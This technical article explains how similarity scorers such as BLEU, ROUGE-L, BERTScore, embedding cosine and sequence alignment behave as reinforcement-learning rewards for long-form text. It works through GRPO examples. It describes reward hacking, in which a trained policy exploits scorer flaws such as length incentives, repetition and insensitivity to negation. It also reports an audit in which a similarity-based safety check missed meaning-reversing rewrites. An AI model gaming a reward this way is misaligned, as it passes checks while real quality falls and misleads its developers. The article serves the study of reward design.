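# Similarity-based scorers as reward signals for training language models on long-form text

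## What a reward signal does when a language model is trained

A similarity scorer compares a text with a reference, which a person or a stronger model wrote for the same request, and returns a number for how alike the two are. Researchers designed the best-known scorers to grade finished machine translations and other generated text. Some researchers now also use them in reinforcement learning as the reward signal, which is the number that training tries to raise. Long-form text is output of several sentences or more for which many wordings, and often many different contents, are acceptable. Whether a similarity scorer works as a reward signal for such text depends a good deal on how training turns a score into a change in the model.

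### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole outputs for each prompt, known in reinforcement learning as a policy. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which moves probability from some outputs to others.

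One round of training runs as follows.

1. The trainer takes a prompt from a dataset.
2. The policy generates several outputs for that prompt. They differ because the sampling is random.
3. A scorer assigns each output a single number, the reward.
4. An update changes the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become likelier and low-scoring ones less likely.

Each round of training starts from the policy updated in the previous round. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this process with classic reinforcement-learning problems such as balancing a pole on a cart, where the system takes many small actions and usually collects reward along the way. With language models, the whole output usually counts as one action and receives one score. This signal is coarse for long-form text. If a 400-word answer has one bad paragraph, the score may drop,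 but it doesn't show where the fault is.

### GRPO and a worked example

A reward of 0.22 could be excellent for one prompt and poor for another, so the update needs something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind most of the experiments on similarity rewards, compares each output with the other outputs sampled for the same prompt. It computes for each one an advantage:

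advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the output more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero doesn't change its probability. Every token in an output gets the same advantage. GRPO also limits the size of each update. In the usual setting, raising a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value doesn't improve the training objective further.

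*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a user asked for the world's population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The paper reports scores for two responses from BLEU, which counts the runs of words an output shares with a reference. The response that labelled its two languages and gave the figure of 6.1 billion scored 0.18, and the other scored 0.10. Suppose a policy had produced both responses in training, along with two more outputs, invented here, that scored 0.30 and 0.22. The four scores would have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of about 0.072.

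| Output | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −1.39 |
| 3 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +1.39 |
| 4 | 0.22 | +0.02 | +0.28 |

Output 1 has the right population figure, and the update still makes it less likely, because two of the other outputs scored higher. (The figures assume that the standard deviation divides by the number of outputs, four. *OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions vary. Dividing by three gives advantages of ±1.20 and ±0.24 instead.)

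Only differences within the group matter here, so adding 0.5 to all four rewards leaves every advantage unchanged. Scoring every answer to a prompt too low by the same amount therefore does no harm, but a scorer is useless if it cannot tell the four answers apart, even when its average score looks sensible.

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, the model has nothing to learn from that group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent and calculate how often they occur when the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. On 215,608 mathematics problems, groups of eight answers would be silent 44 percent of the time. Similarity scores are finely graded and rarely tie exactly, so almost every group produces an update, which looks like an advantage.

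Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences in reward. If the four rewards in the example had a tenth of their spread (0.198, 0.190, 0.210 and 0.202), the standard deviation would also be a tenth as large, and the advantages would still be −0.28, −1.39, +1.39 and +0.28. A gap of 0.02 between best and worst, which might come from a few words, would then push the policy as hard as a gap of 0.20 did.

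Right-or-wrong rewards have some protection against this. With eight answers, the smallest standard deviation above zero is about 0.33, which occurs when one answer's reward differs from the other seven, so the division can at most triple a difference. Graded scores have no such floor, and in the squeezed group the division multiplies differences by nearly 140. Groups like that may be common in long-form text. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, report that standard similarity scorers give similar scores to clearly better and clearly worse responses.

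Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained models on easy and hard mathematics problems, with and without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. On the easy problems, the policy soon answered consistently, the spread of rewards collapsed, and training was more stable without the division. On the hard problems, the spread stayed wide and the division made little difference. The arithmetic is the same for similarity scores, but the result may not carry over unchanged.

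Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, but a constant of, say, 0.0001 would barely change the squeezed group's advantages. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, so the squeezed group's advantages shrink to ±0.01 and ±0.002 and the group counts for a tenth as much as the original one. Liu and colleagues prefer to subtract the group's mean and then divide by the standard deviation of the whole training batch, which covers many prompts.

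*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which proposed Dr. GRPO, identifies a length bias in GRPO that can make incorrect responses grow longer and longer. Standard GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each output, so a bad answer of 400 tokens receives half as much correction per token as an equally bad one of 200. This bias matters for long-form text, where length is free to vary, regardless of which scorer is used.

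### The penalty for drifting away

Reinforcement learning starts from a model that can already write fluent, sensible prose, and a reward for resembling a reference does not directly protect the rest of what the model can do. Most recipes therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To estimate it, take an output that the policy has sampled, divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average over many outputs. An output that has become twice as likely contributes about 0.69, one that has become ten times as likely about 2.3, and one whose probability has not changed contributes nothing. The trainer chooses β. As Lambert explains,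 a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point and a smaller one leaves it freer to chase reward. (The literature calls the starting model the "reference model", which has nothing to do with a reference text.)

GRPO applies the KL penalty in a separate term, so it does not affect the advantages. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, has no KL term in its objective.

The KL penalty measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Drift towards better writing is therefore penalised as much as equal drift towards a quirk of the scorer. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move to optimise that proxy but doesn't make the proxy more accurate.

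### Where the score can come from

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a simpler way to use references. It trains the model to predict the reference text token by token. The model does not try out its own answers, sees no examples of what to avoid, and gets no credit for an equally good answer in different words. With a similarity reward, the model writes its own answers and gets a higher reward the closer they are to the reference. Both methods need the same data, prompts paired with references, but SFT takes much less compute. This makes SFT the obvious baseline, and there is little reason to use a similarity reward that cannot beat it.

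Reinforcement learning has mostly used scores from sources other than similarity-based scorers. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training runs and their failures, Verma (2026) distinguishes scores given by a learned judge from scores computed by a program.

The learned judge is a reward model, a neural network that developers train on human preferences, typically pairs of answers with the better one marked. Once trained, it scores new answers without needing a reference. Reward models can learn qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, but they need a lot of training data and computation. One small model that Li and colleagues used for comparison took 80,000 training examples. The computation adds up because the loop has to score every output in every group; Chang and colleagues found that BLEU could be up to 48 times faster than their reward model of 8 billion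 parameters. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, point out that reward models often rely on superficial features, and Li and colleagues observed that scores from their comparison model often followed length more than content.

The program needs fewer resources where it is available. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. Training with this kind of reward is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program doesn't check how the model reached the answer, which is mostly harmless when the answer is a number that is hard to guess, but less so when guessing works. Liu and colleagues cut back the true-or-false problems in their training data because models were getting them right through faulty reasoning.

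### Why long-form text has no such rule

An essay has no final answer to look up. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a harmful request, to which a good reply should explain the risk, refuse, cite the relevant rule and offer a safer alternative. A program could search for a phrase that signals each part, but it could not tell from those phrases whether the explanation was correct or the alternative useful. Many other kinds of writing, such as poems, do not even have an agreed list of parts.

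Comparison with a reference is attractive here because it needs no human preference data, and the simplest scorers need no neural network either. References often exist already. Chang and colleagues drew theirs from a public collection of 939,000 prompts with answers, and a strong model can write more. The reference serves the same purpose as the known answer in mathematics, but the scorer measures how close the output is to the reference instead of checking whether it is correct.

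That substitution is the method's weak point. Chang and colleagues argue for the method but list several objections to it. Good references for complex tasks can cost more than preference judgments. Many requests, such as those for creative writing, have no single right answer. One reference may not capture everything readers want, such as both helpfulness and factual accuracy. The scorers are also unreliable and can be gamed.

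### Scoring a report and steering a model

The last objection matters much more in training than in ordinary evaluation. When researchers use a scorer as an evaluation metric, the outputs already exist and the score doesn't change them. If the scorer badly overrates one output in a hundred, the average is slightly wrong.

When the same scorer is used in training, the policy eventually samples one of the outputs it overrates, and that output gets the largest advantage in its group. The update makes the output more likely, so later groups contain more outputs like it, and a flaw that affected one output in a hundred can end up affecting most of them. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls or stays flat.

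When a scorer agrees with human readers on a fixed set of outputs, that agreement has been tested only on outputs that nobody had optimised against the scorer. Chang and colleagues first checked how often BLEU and human users preferred the same answer in pairs of existing chatbot answers, on 889 prompts. In a separate experiment, they then trained models with BLEU as the reward and judged the results by other means, including a human evaluation.

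## Scoring by shared words and by embeddings

BLEU and similar scorers count the words an output shares with a reference. Other scorers use a neural network to turn text into vectors and measure how close the vectors are. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces the use of both kinds as rewards to translation, captioning and summarisation systems from about 2016 onwards. Researchers first trained those systems on word-overlap scores and began using meaning-based scores around 2018.

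### BLEU

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, it computes a precision, pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU clips the count, so an n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference, and repeating it beyond that doesn't add matches. For example, an output that repeats the word "heart" five times and contains nothing else would have a p₁ of 1/5 against a reference that uses the word once.

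Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since a single correct word has a p₁ of 1. BLEU therefore averages the four precisions (geometrically) and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. With several references, the matches for each n-gram are capped at its highest count in any single reference, and r is the length of the reference closest in length to the output.

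BLEU originally pooled counts over a whole test set of translations, which almost always contains some four-word match. A reward has to score one output at a time, and many outputs share no four-word run with their reference, which makes p₄ zero and therefore the whole product zero. Chang and colleagues apply smoothing to prevent this. One common method, used for the BLEU figures in the examples below, adds 1 to both the number of matches and the number of n-grams for every n.

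### ROUGE-L and the enlarged heart

ROUGE-L comes from the evaluation of summaries. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of the LCS divided by the length of the output, and recall is the length of the LCS divided by the length of the reference. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

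This works out as twice the length of the LCS divided by the combined length of the two texts.

Suppose a model writes radiology reports, and the reference reads "the heart is not enlarged". One output contradicts the reference, and another agrees with it in different words.

| Output | Correct? | LCS | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the heart is enlarged | no | 4 words | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
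| heart size is normal | yes | 2 words | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The false sentence has four of the reference's five words in the right order and lacks only "not". The true sentence shares just "heart" and "is". If a GRPO group contained only these two outputs, the false one would get an advantage of +1 and the true one −1, whichever of the two scorers supplied the reward. (Without smoothing, BLEU would be zero for both, because neither shares a four-word run with the reference, and the group would have no effect on the policy.)

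Neither scorer weights words by how much they matter to the meaning. Under ROUGE-L, dropping "not" from the reference sentence lowers the score exactly as much as dropping "the", and changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg lowers it as much as changing "about" to "roughly".

Word order is another weakness. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) points out that BLEU only mildly penalises an output that swaps cause and effect, especially when the two clauses are long. For the reference "the patient fell because the floor was wet", the reversed "the floor was wet because the patient fell" gets a BLEU of 0.64, while the accurate "wet floors made the patient fall" gets 0.22. ROUGE-L penalises the change in order more, giving the reversed sentence 0.50, but it still scores the accurate one lower, at 0.29.

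Adding references helps to some extent. If "heart size is normal" becomes a second reference in the first example, the true output gets a perfect BLEU score and now ranks above the false one. The false output's score also rises, from 0.55 to 0.71, because the reference closest in length is now four words long and the brevity penalty disappears. But with long-form text, nobody can list all the acceptable wordings, let alone all the acceptable contents.

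### How length changes the counts

If the sentence about the heart is part of a 200-word reference report, an output that copies the report exactly except for the missing "not" gets a ROUGE-L of 0.997 and a BLEU of 0.987. The missing word lowers ROUGE-L by only 0.0025, compared with 0.11 when the sentence is scored alone.

Two sampled reports of 200 words will differ in dozens of places, and ten extra words that happen to line up with the reference add about 0.05 to ROUGE-L, 20 times the penalty for the "not". GRPO can magnify small differences, as described above, so that tiny penalty might be enough if the outputs were otherwise identical. In most groups, though, whether training reinforces an output with one dangerous error depends on how closely the rest of its wording happens to match the reference.

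Chang and colleagues suspect a related effect in BLEU. The number of unmatched n-grams grows with response length, which they think obscures any signal that could distinguish two responses.

The brevity penalty causes a separate problem when the references are long. In Chang and colleagues' data, references written by Gemini-2.5-Pro were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with. At that ratio the brevity penalty is exp(−3.5), or about 0.03, which is the highest score possible even for an answer made up entirely of matching phrases. Making the answer 20 percent longer would raise that ceiling to 0.064. The score would more than double if the precision held up, which strongly rewards the policy for writing more. References from Claude-3.7-Sonnet were 1.6 times as long as the answers, which gives a more reasonable penalty of 0.55.

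### BERTScore

Word-overlap scorers fail on paraphrase because they only recognise identical words. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". They designed BERTScore to fix this by measuring how similar words are instead of requiring exact matches.

It works as follows.

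1. A language model such as BERT reads the reference and assigns a vector to every token. It then does the same for the output. The vectors depend on context, so "bank" gets different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.
2. The scorer computes the cosine similarity between every token in the reference and every token in the output.
3. For recall, each reference token takes the most similar token in the output, and the scorer averages these best similarities over the reference.
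4. For precision, each output token takes the most similar token in the reference, and the scorer averages over the output.
5. F1 combines precision and recall as in ROUGE-L.

The matching is greedy, so each token is paired with its best match, even if other tokens are paired with the same one. Matches are not clipped and do not have to come in order.

In the enlarged-heart example, "the", "heart", "is" and "enlarged" all appear in the false output too. Their vectors differ slightly between the two sentences because only one contains "not". The word "not" has no real counterpart, so it is matched to the most similar token available. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the four shared words match at 0.95 and "not" at 0.60. Recall is then (4 × 0.95 + 0.60) / 5 = 0.88. The negation can lower the score through its own poor match and through the changes in the other vectors, but it is still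 only one of five tokens.

BERTScore can also weight tokens by how rare they are. The weight, known as inverse document frequency, is −log of the share of reference sentences that contain the token. This makes sense for names and technical terms, but it gives negation little weight because "not" is common. If "not" occurred in half of the references and "enlarged" in one of every hundred, their weights would be 0.69 and 4.61.

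Raw BERTScores tend to crowd into a narrow range. To make them easier to read, Zhang and colleagues estimate a baseline b, the average score over a million pairs of random sentences, and rescale:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

After rescaling, a random pair gets about 0 and a perfect match still gets 1. As Zhang and colleagues say, this doesn't change how the scorer ranks texts. It also leaves the advantages in standard GRPO unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO skips that division, so the larger score differences would produce larger updates.

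Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems and found that it correlated better with human judgments than existing metrics did. But translated sentences and captions are short, and good ones stay fairly close to their references.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reference Answers*, use BERTScore as a reward for general chatbot answers. Their method, RefAlign, takes only the recall and multiplies it by a factor that slightly favours shorter answers:

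reward = (1 + 1 / (C + output length)) × recall

The constant C controls the strength of this preference. With C at 100, for instance, the factor would be 1.005 for a 100-token answer and 1.002 for a 400-token one. Recall needs some correction of this kind because it doesn't directly penalize extra material. Adding a false paragraph gives every reference token more tokens it could match, so recall will tend to stay the same or go up.

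Zhao and colleagues also measured the BERTScore between the preferred and the rejected answer in about 112,000 pairs from a dataset of human preferences published by Anthropic. The average F1 was only 0.054, close to the 0 expected for two random sentences. They find this encouraging because, if good and bad answers differ so much, closeness to a good answer may help to identify other good ones. But the low figure might equally mean that any two free-form answers to the same question score near 0, even if both are good. Comparing pairs of good answers would show which explanation is right.

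BERTScore averages over all tokens, so in longer texts it dilutes local errors just as the word counts do. Greedy matching can also partly hide an error by pairing a word with one from an unrelated sentence. If a 200-word report drops the "not" from the sentence about the heart but says elsewhere that the lungs are not inflamed, the reference's "not" can match that one. The match is imperfect because the vectors encode context, but it is much better than a match with "is" or "the". BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens at once, so longer texts have to be cut or split.

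### One vector for a whole text

A simpler use of embeddings is to have a network, usually called an encoder, turn the whole text into one vector of several hundred numbers or more. The similarity of two texts is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

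Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, use this number as a reward for translating between Tibetan and Chinese and for writing Tibetan headlines. They pass it through a threshold first. If s is the cosine similarity between an output and its reference, then

reward = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ) / (1 − τ) otherwise

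The threshold τ (tau) represents the minimal adequacy that the model has already reached after a short round of supervised fine-tuning. It is meant to focus training on improving decent outputs and ignore noisy differences between bad ones.

For example, if τ were 0.5, outputs with similarities of 0.40, 0.48, 0.60 and 0.75 would get rewards of 0, 0, 0.20 and 0.50.

| Cosine similarity | Advantage without threshold | Reward with τ = 0.5 | Advantage with threshold |
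|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −1.19 | 0 | −0.86 |
| 0.48 | −0.59 | 0 | −0.86 |
| 0.60 | +0.32 | 0.20 | +0.12 |
| 0.75 | +1.46 | 0.50 | +1.59 |

The two worst outputs now tie, and the best one is reinforced somewhat more strongly. If all four similarities had been above 0.5, the formula would only have shifted and stretched them, and GRPO's normalization would have cancelled both changes. If all four had been below 0.5, they would have received the same reward and given no training signal. In plain GRPO, then, only the threshold affects training, because the rescaling cancels out.

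The rescaling does matter in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' full reward, which is 1.5 times the similarity reward plus 1 point if the output stays in one language. With a τ of 0.5, the rescaling doubles the weight of similarity relative to that point. The language check is a simple rule about which scripts appear in the text. They added it because their multilingual encoder can give a high similarity to a mixture of Tibetan and Chinese. This weakness is typical of embeddings, because an encoder trained to place translations close together is, by design, largely insensitive to which language a text is in.

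They adapted the encoder on Chinese-Tibetan translation pairs and capped outputs at 256 tokens. Essays and reports are harder to represent with a single vector, because it has to cover every claim in the text. As a simplified example, suppose the vector for a 20-sentence text is the average of 20 sentence vectors, all of the same length and at right angles to one another. Replacing one sentence with an unrelated one would leave the cosine similarity between the old and new texts at 19/20, or 0.95. If the new sentence is instead a false version of the old one, and their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the similarity between the texts is 19.9/20, or 0.995. Sentences in a real text share a topic, so their vectors point in similar directions and the similarity between the texts would be even higher.

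### Tests with negated sentences and altered facts

Researchers have tested in several ways whether a false version of a sentence gets a vector close to the original's.

A sentence and its negation can have very similar embeddings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence saying that funding for Fulbright grants "may be available" with a copy saying that it "may very well be available". Their embeddings, from an encoder called SONAR, have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raises the similarity to 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) cites the same problem with much shorter sentences, such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school".

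*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares three sentences. The first two are headlines about how a study of polar bears could help fight obesity, which human annotators rated 0.96 for similarity. The third negates the first. An encoder that tracks meaning should place the first headline closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. The paper calls failure to do this "negation blindness".

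*Sentence Smith* (2025) also tests embedding models with altered sentences, but does so systematically, making controlled edits to produce "foils" and counting how often these cause errors. Foils that reversed a sentence's polarity caused errors in 29.17 percent of cases, and replacing a word with its antonym had a similar effect. The models differed considerably, and sentence-t5-large performed best in every category.

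The training data probably explains some of this. *When Claims Evolve* (2025), which studies how well encoders match edited claims to published fact-checks, found that Sentence-T5 models react strongly to negation. Their training relied on natural language inference data, which includes pairs of contradictory sentences, and may have taught them to give such sentences dissimilar embeddings. Encoders trained on more varied data reacted less. Reacting less helps with finding fact-checks, because a claim and its denial need the same one, but it would be a defect in a reward signal. The paper also found that edits such as changing capital letters to lower case considerably hurt some encoders' retrieval, so an embedding can be sensitive to differences that don't matter as well as insensitive to ones that do.

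The most detailed test, which covers numbers as well as negation, is Frias (2026), *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. Frias audited a safety check in a working AI system. The check compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, and it caught none of them because all scored between 0.832 and 0.9997. One rewrite, about patients with chest tightness, changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

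A reward has no alarm threshold, so for training it matters more whether the faithful rewrites scored higher than the altered ones. Frias measures this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faithful rewrite scores above a randomly chosen altered one. Random scoring would give 0.5, and 0 means that the altered rewrite always scores higher. The results for four kinds of alteration, on two separately written sets of sentences, were as follows.

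| Alteration | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" becomes "should") | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Negation | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Accuracy was near chance for negation and far worse for changed quantities. An instruction with the wrong number nearly always scored closer to the original than a correct instruction in different words. The sample has only 15 faithful rewrites and a handful of sentences for each kind of alteration, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the direction is consistent across both sets.

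Frias then asks whether the encoders fail to capture meaning or whether differences in wording just mask it in the scores. People usually change a word or two to reverse a sentence's meaning, but replace nearly all the words to paraphrase a sentence. In Frias's material, the words shared with the original made up 72 percent of all the distinct words in the two texts for a typical reversal, and 6 percent for a typical full rewrite. A test that compares the two kinds of sentence therefore confounds differences in meaning with differences in wording. This criticism applies to the polar bear headlines too.

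To separate meaning from wording, Frias wrote four variants of each of 20 sentences: the same meaning in similar words, the same meaning in different words, the opposite meaning in similar words, and the opposite meaning in different words. Nine encoder configurations then scored all 80 pairs. When the comparison didn't control for wording, the AUROC was 0 in 13 of 18 cases. When the amount of shared wording was held constant, it rose to between 0.44 and 0.82. The two strongest encoders did better, at 0.79 to 0.90, at separating a reversal from a paraphrase with equally high overlap. In that range, a reversal still scores higher than the paraphrase between a tenth and a fifth of the time. This is roughly in line with the 29 percent in *Sentence Smith*, although the two tests measure different things.

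Reversing a sentence's meaning does change the score from a good encoder, but changing its wording affects the score more. This limits the encoder's usefulness as a reward signal, because training uses the whole score and can't hold wording constant. Frias put one of the strongest encoders into the audited safety check, and it did no better than chance. A formula that corrected for shared words reached 75 percent accuracy on the first test sentences, but 53 percent on sentences written in a separate session.

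These tests may still be harsher than the conditions at the start of training, because most of them use altered sentences that keep much of the original's wording. A policy generates text without access to the reference, so it would seldom happen to produce the reference with one word flipped, except in formulaic writing such as radiology reports, where stock phrases like "the heart is not enlarged" are the norm. But near-copies should become more common as training pushes the outputs closer to the references.

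Swapped names have been studied less. The nearest thing to a test is PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share almost all their words but often differ in meaning, for example because two names are swapped. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues report that BERTScore held up better on PAWS than other metrics did. Frias's audit has no category for swapped names.

Better encoders are one possible remedy. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* describes training an encoder further on sets of three sentences, written by a language model, that contrast statements with negated and hedged versions. Anyone using such an encoder as a reward would first need to test it on text from a different source, because Frias's correction looked good until it was tested on someone else's sentences.

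### Inputs, cost and blind spots

Unlike word counts, BERTScore and whole-text embeddings require a neural network, but it is usually much smaller than a reward model. Zhao and colleagues used a 750-million-parameter network for BERTScore, while Chang and colleagues used a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

| Family | Inputs | Cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU, ROUGE-L) | Words of the output and of one or more references | Very low: counting only | Correct paraphrases score low; "not" and numbers count no more than other words |
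| Token embeddings (BERTScore) | A vector for every token in both texts | Moderate: one network pass per text, then 160,000 comparisons for two 400-token texts | Local errors average out; tokens can match the wrong sentence; recall alone ignores false additions |
| Whole-text embeddings (cosine similarity) | One vector for each text | Moderate: one network pass per output, then a single comparison; reference vectors can be stored | Wrong details in text on the right topic; changed quantities; mixed languages if the encoder is multilingual |

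## Scoring by sequence alignment

Sequence alignment pairs each element of one text with at most one element of the other, and the pairs must follow the same order in both texts. The elements can be words, sentences, reasoning steps or records in a list. In BERTScore, by contrast, a token can match any token in the other text, and several tokens can share the same match. In an alignment, elements without a suitable partner stay unpaired. Every pair and every unpaired element has a score, and the algorithm finds the alignment with the highest total.

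### The Needleman-Wunsch algorithm

Saul Needleman and Christian Wunsch published the standard algorithm in 1970 to compare the amino acid sequences of proteins. It needs a score for a pair of equal elements (a match), a score for a pair of different elements (a mismatch) and a score for an unpaired element (a gap). The examples below use +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch or a gap.

Trying every alignment is hopeless for all but the shortest texts, because two sequences of 20 sentences have more than 200 trillion. The algorithm avoids this through dynamic programming, which means solving small versions of a problem first and building the larger solutions from them. Let D[i, j] be the best score for aligning the first i elements of the reference with the first j elements of the output. Such an alignment can end in only three ways: it pairs the two last elements, leaves the last reference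 element unpaired, or leaves the last output element unpaired. With s(i, j) for the match or mismatch score and g for the gap score, this gives

D[i, j] = the largest of

- D[i−1, j−1] + s(i, j)
- D[i−1, j] + g
- D[i, j−1] + g

The table starts from D[0, 0] = 0. Along the top and left edges, one sequence is empty, so each element of the other is matched with a gap. This gives D[i, 0] = i × g and D[0, j] = j × g.

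Suppose the reference has the steps a, b, c and the output has b, a, c. The completed table below has the reference down the side and the output across the top.

| | start | b | a | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| **a** | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **b** | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **c** | −3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The bottom right cell holds the final score, 0. It is the largest of −1 + 1 (pairing the two c's), −1 − 1 (leaving the reference's c unpaired) and −1 − 1 (leaving the output's c unpaired). Tracing the choices back from that cell recovers the alignment. Two alignments tie for the best score. One pairs the a's and the c's, the other pairs the b's and the c's, and each leaves two letters unpaired. No alignment can pair all three letters, because the pairs for a and b would cross.

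The number of cells to fill is the product of the two texts' lengths, like the number of comparisons in BERTScore. Two texts of 20 sentences each need only 400 cells, which is few enough to compute for a reward. The method becomes impractical for whole books, since two books of a million words each would need a trillion cells.

If a match scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the final score is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is used to compute ROUGE-L. The penalties let the designer set how much an omission, an addition or a substitution lowers the score, but they don't account for what the words mean. In the enlarged-heart example, the false sentence scores 3 (four matches and one gap) and the true one scores −2.

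### Edit distance, local alignment, time warping and block matching

Several other methods also compare sequences in order, but they treat additions, omissions and repetitions differently.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. It is the negative of the Needleman-Wunsch score when a match scores 0 and each mismatch or gapped position scores −1, so lower is better.

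The Smith-Waterman algorithm finds the best local alignment, the stretch of one sequence that best matches a stretch of the other. Its recurrence has a fourth option, 0, which lets an alignment restart at any cell, and the final score is the highest value anywhere in the table. Biologists use it to find a shared segment in two otherwise unrelated proteins. Steps outside the best stretch don't affect the score. If an output contains a, b, c with five irrelevant steps around them, Needleman-Wunsch scores it 3 − 5 = −2, while Smith-Waterman scores it 3, the same as a perfect copy.

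Dynamic time warping (DTW) comes from the comparison of signals that run at different speeds, such as a word spoken slowly and the same word spoken fast. Gulluk and Gevaert (2026), in *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision*, use it to compare chains of reasoning about medical images, as part of a training reward. They define a warping path as a series of pairs that obeys three rules:

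- The path starts with the first elements of both sequences and ends with the last elements of both.
- It never goes backwards in either sequence.
- Each move advances by one element in one sequence or in both.

The DTW distance is the total cost of the cheapest path. DTW has no gaps. Every element has to be part of some pair, and one element can be part of several. The recurrence is therefore

D[i, j] = cost(i, j) + the smallest of D[i−1, j−1], D[i−1, j] and D[i, j−1]

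Python's standard library has a class called SequenceMatcher, which many programmers use because it needs no installation. It finds the longest block of consecutive elements that both sequences contain, then does the same with whatever is left on either side of that block, and so on. If M is the number of elements in all the blocks and T is the combined length of the two sequences, the score is

ratio = 2 × M / T

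This is the F1 formula from ROUGE-L with a different way of counting the matched elements. The two counts can differ because SequenceMatcher matches the longest block first and keeps that match. Suppose the reference is a, b, c, d, e and the output is d, e, a, x, b, x, c. The longest block, "d, e", is at the end of the reference and the start of the output, so there is nothing left to compare on either side of it. M is 2 and the ratio is 0.33, although the longest common subsequence is a, b, c, which would give 0.50. By default, SequenceMatcher also ignores very common elements when it looks for blocks in sequences of 200 elements or more. If the elements are characters, these include most letters of the alphabet.

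The following table compares the methods on the reference a, b, c. For DTW, the distance between two elements is 0 if they are equal and 1 otherwise.

| Output | Needleman-Wunsch (higher is better) | Smith-Waterman (higher is better) | Edit distance (lower is better) | DTW (lower is better) | SequenceMatcher (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| b, c | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
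| a, a, a, b, c | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |

DTW does not penalize exact repetition. All three a's in the third output pair with the single a in the reference at zero distance, so the padded output scores the same as a perfect copy. Gulluk and Gevaert value this kind of pairing because it tolerates a model that spreads one reference step over two sentences, which Needleman-Wunsch would penalize with a gap. If the scorer compares sentence embeddings, a reworded repetition adds only the small distance between the two wordings.

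Whether DTW rewards repetition also depends on the choice of normalisation. Gulluk and Gevaert divide the total cost by the number of reference steps, which neither rewards nor penalises repetition. Dividing by the number of pairs on the path would reward it. For example, the output a, x, c has one wrong step in three pairs, for an average cost of 0.33, while a, a, a, x, c has one in five, for an average of 0.20.

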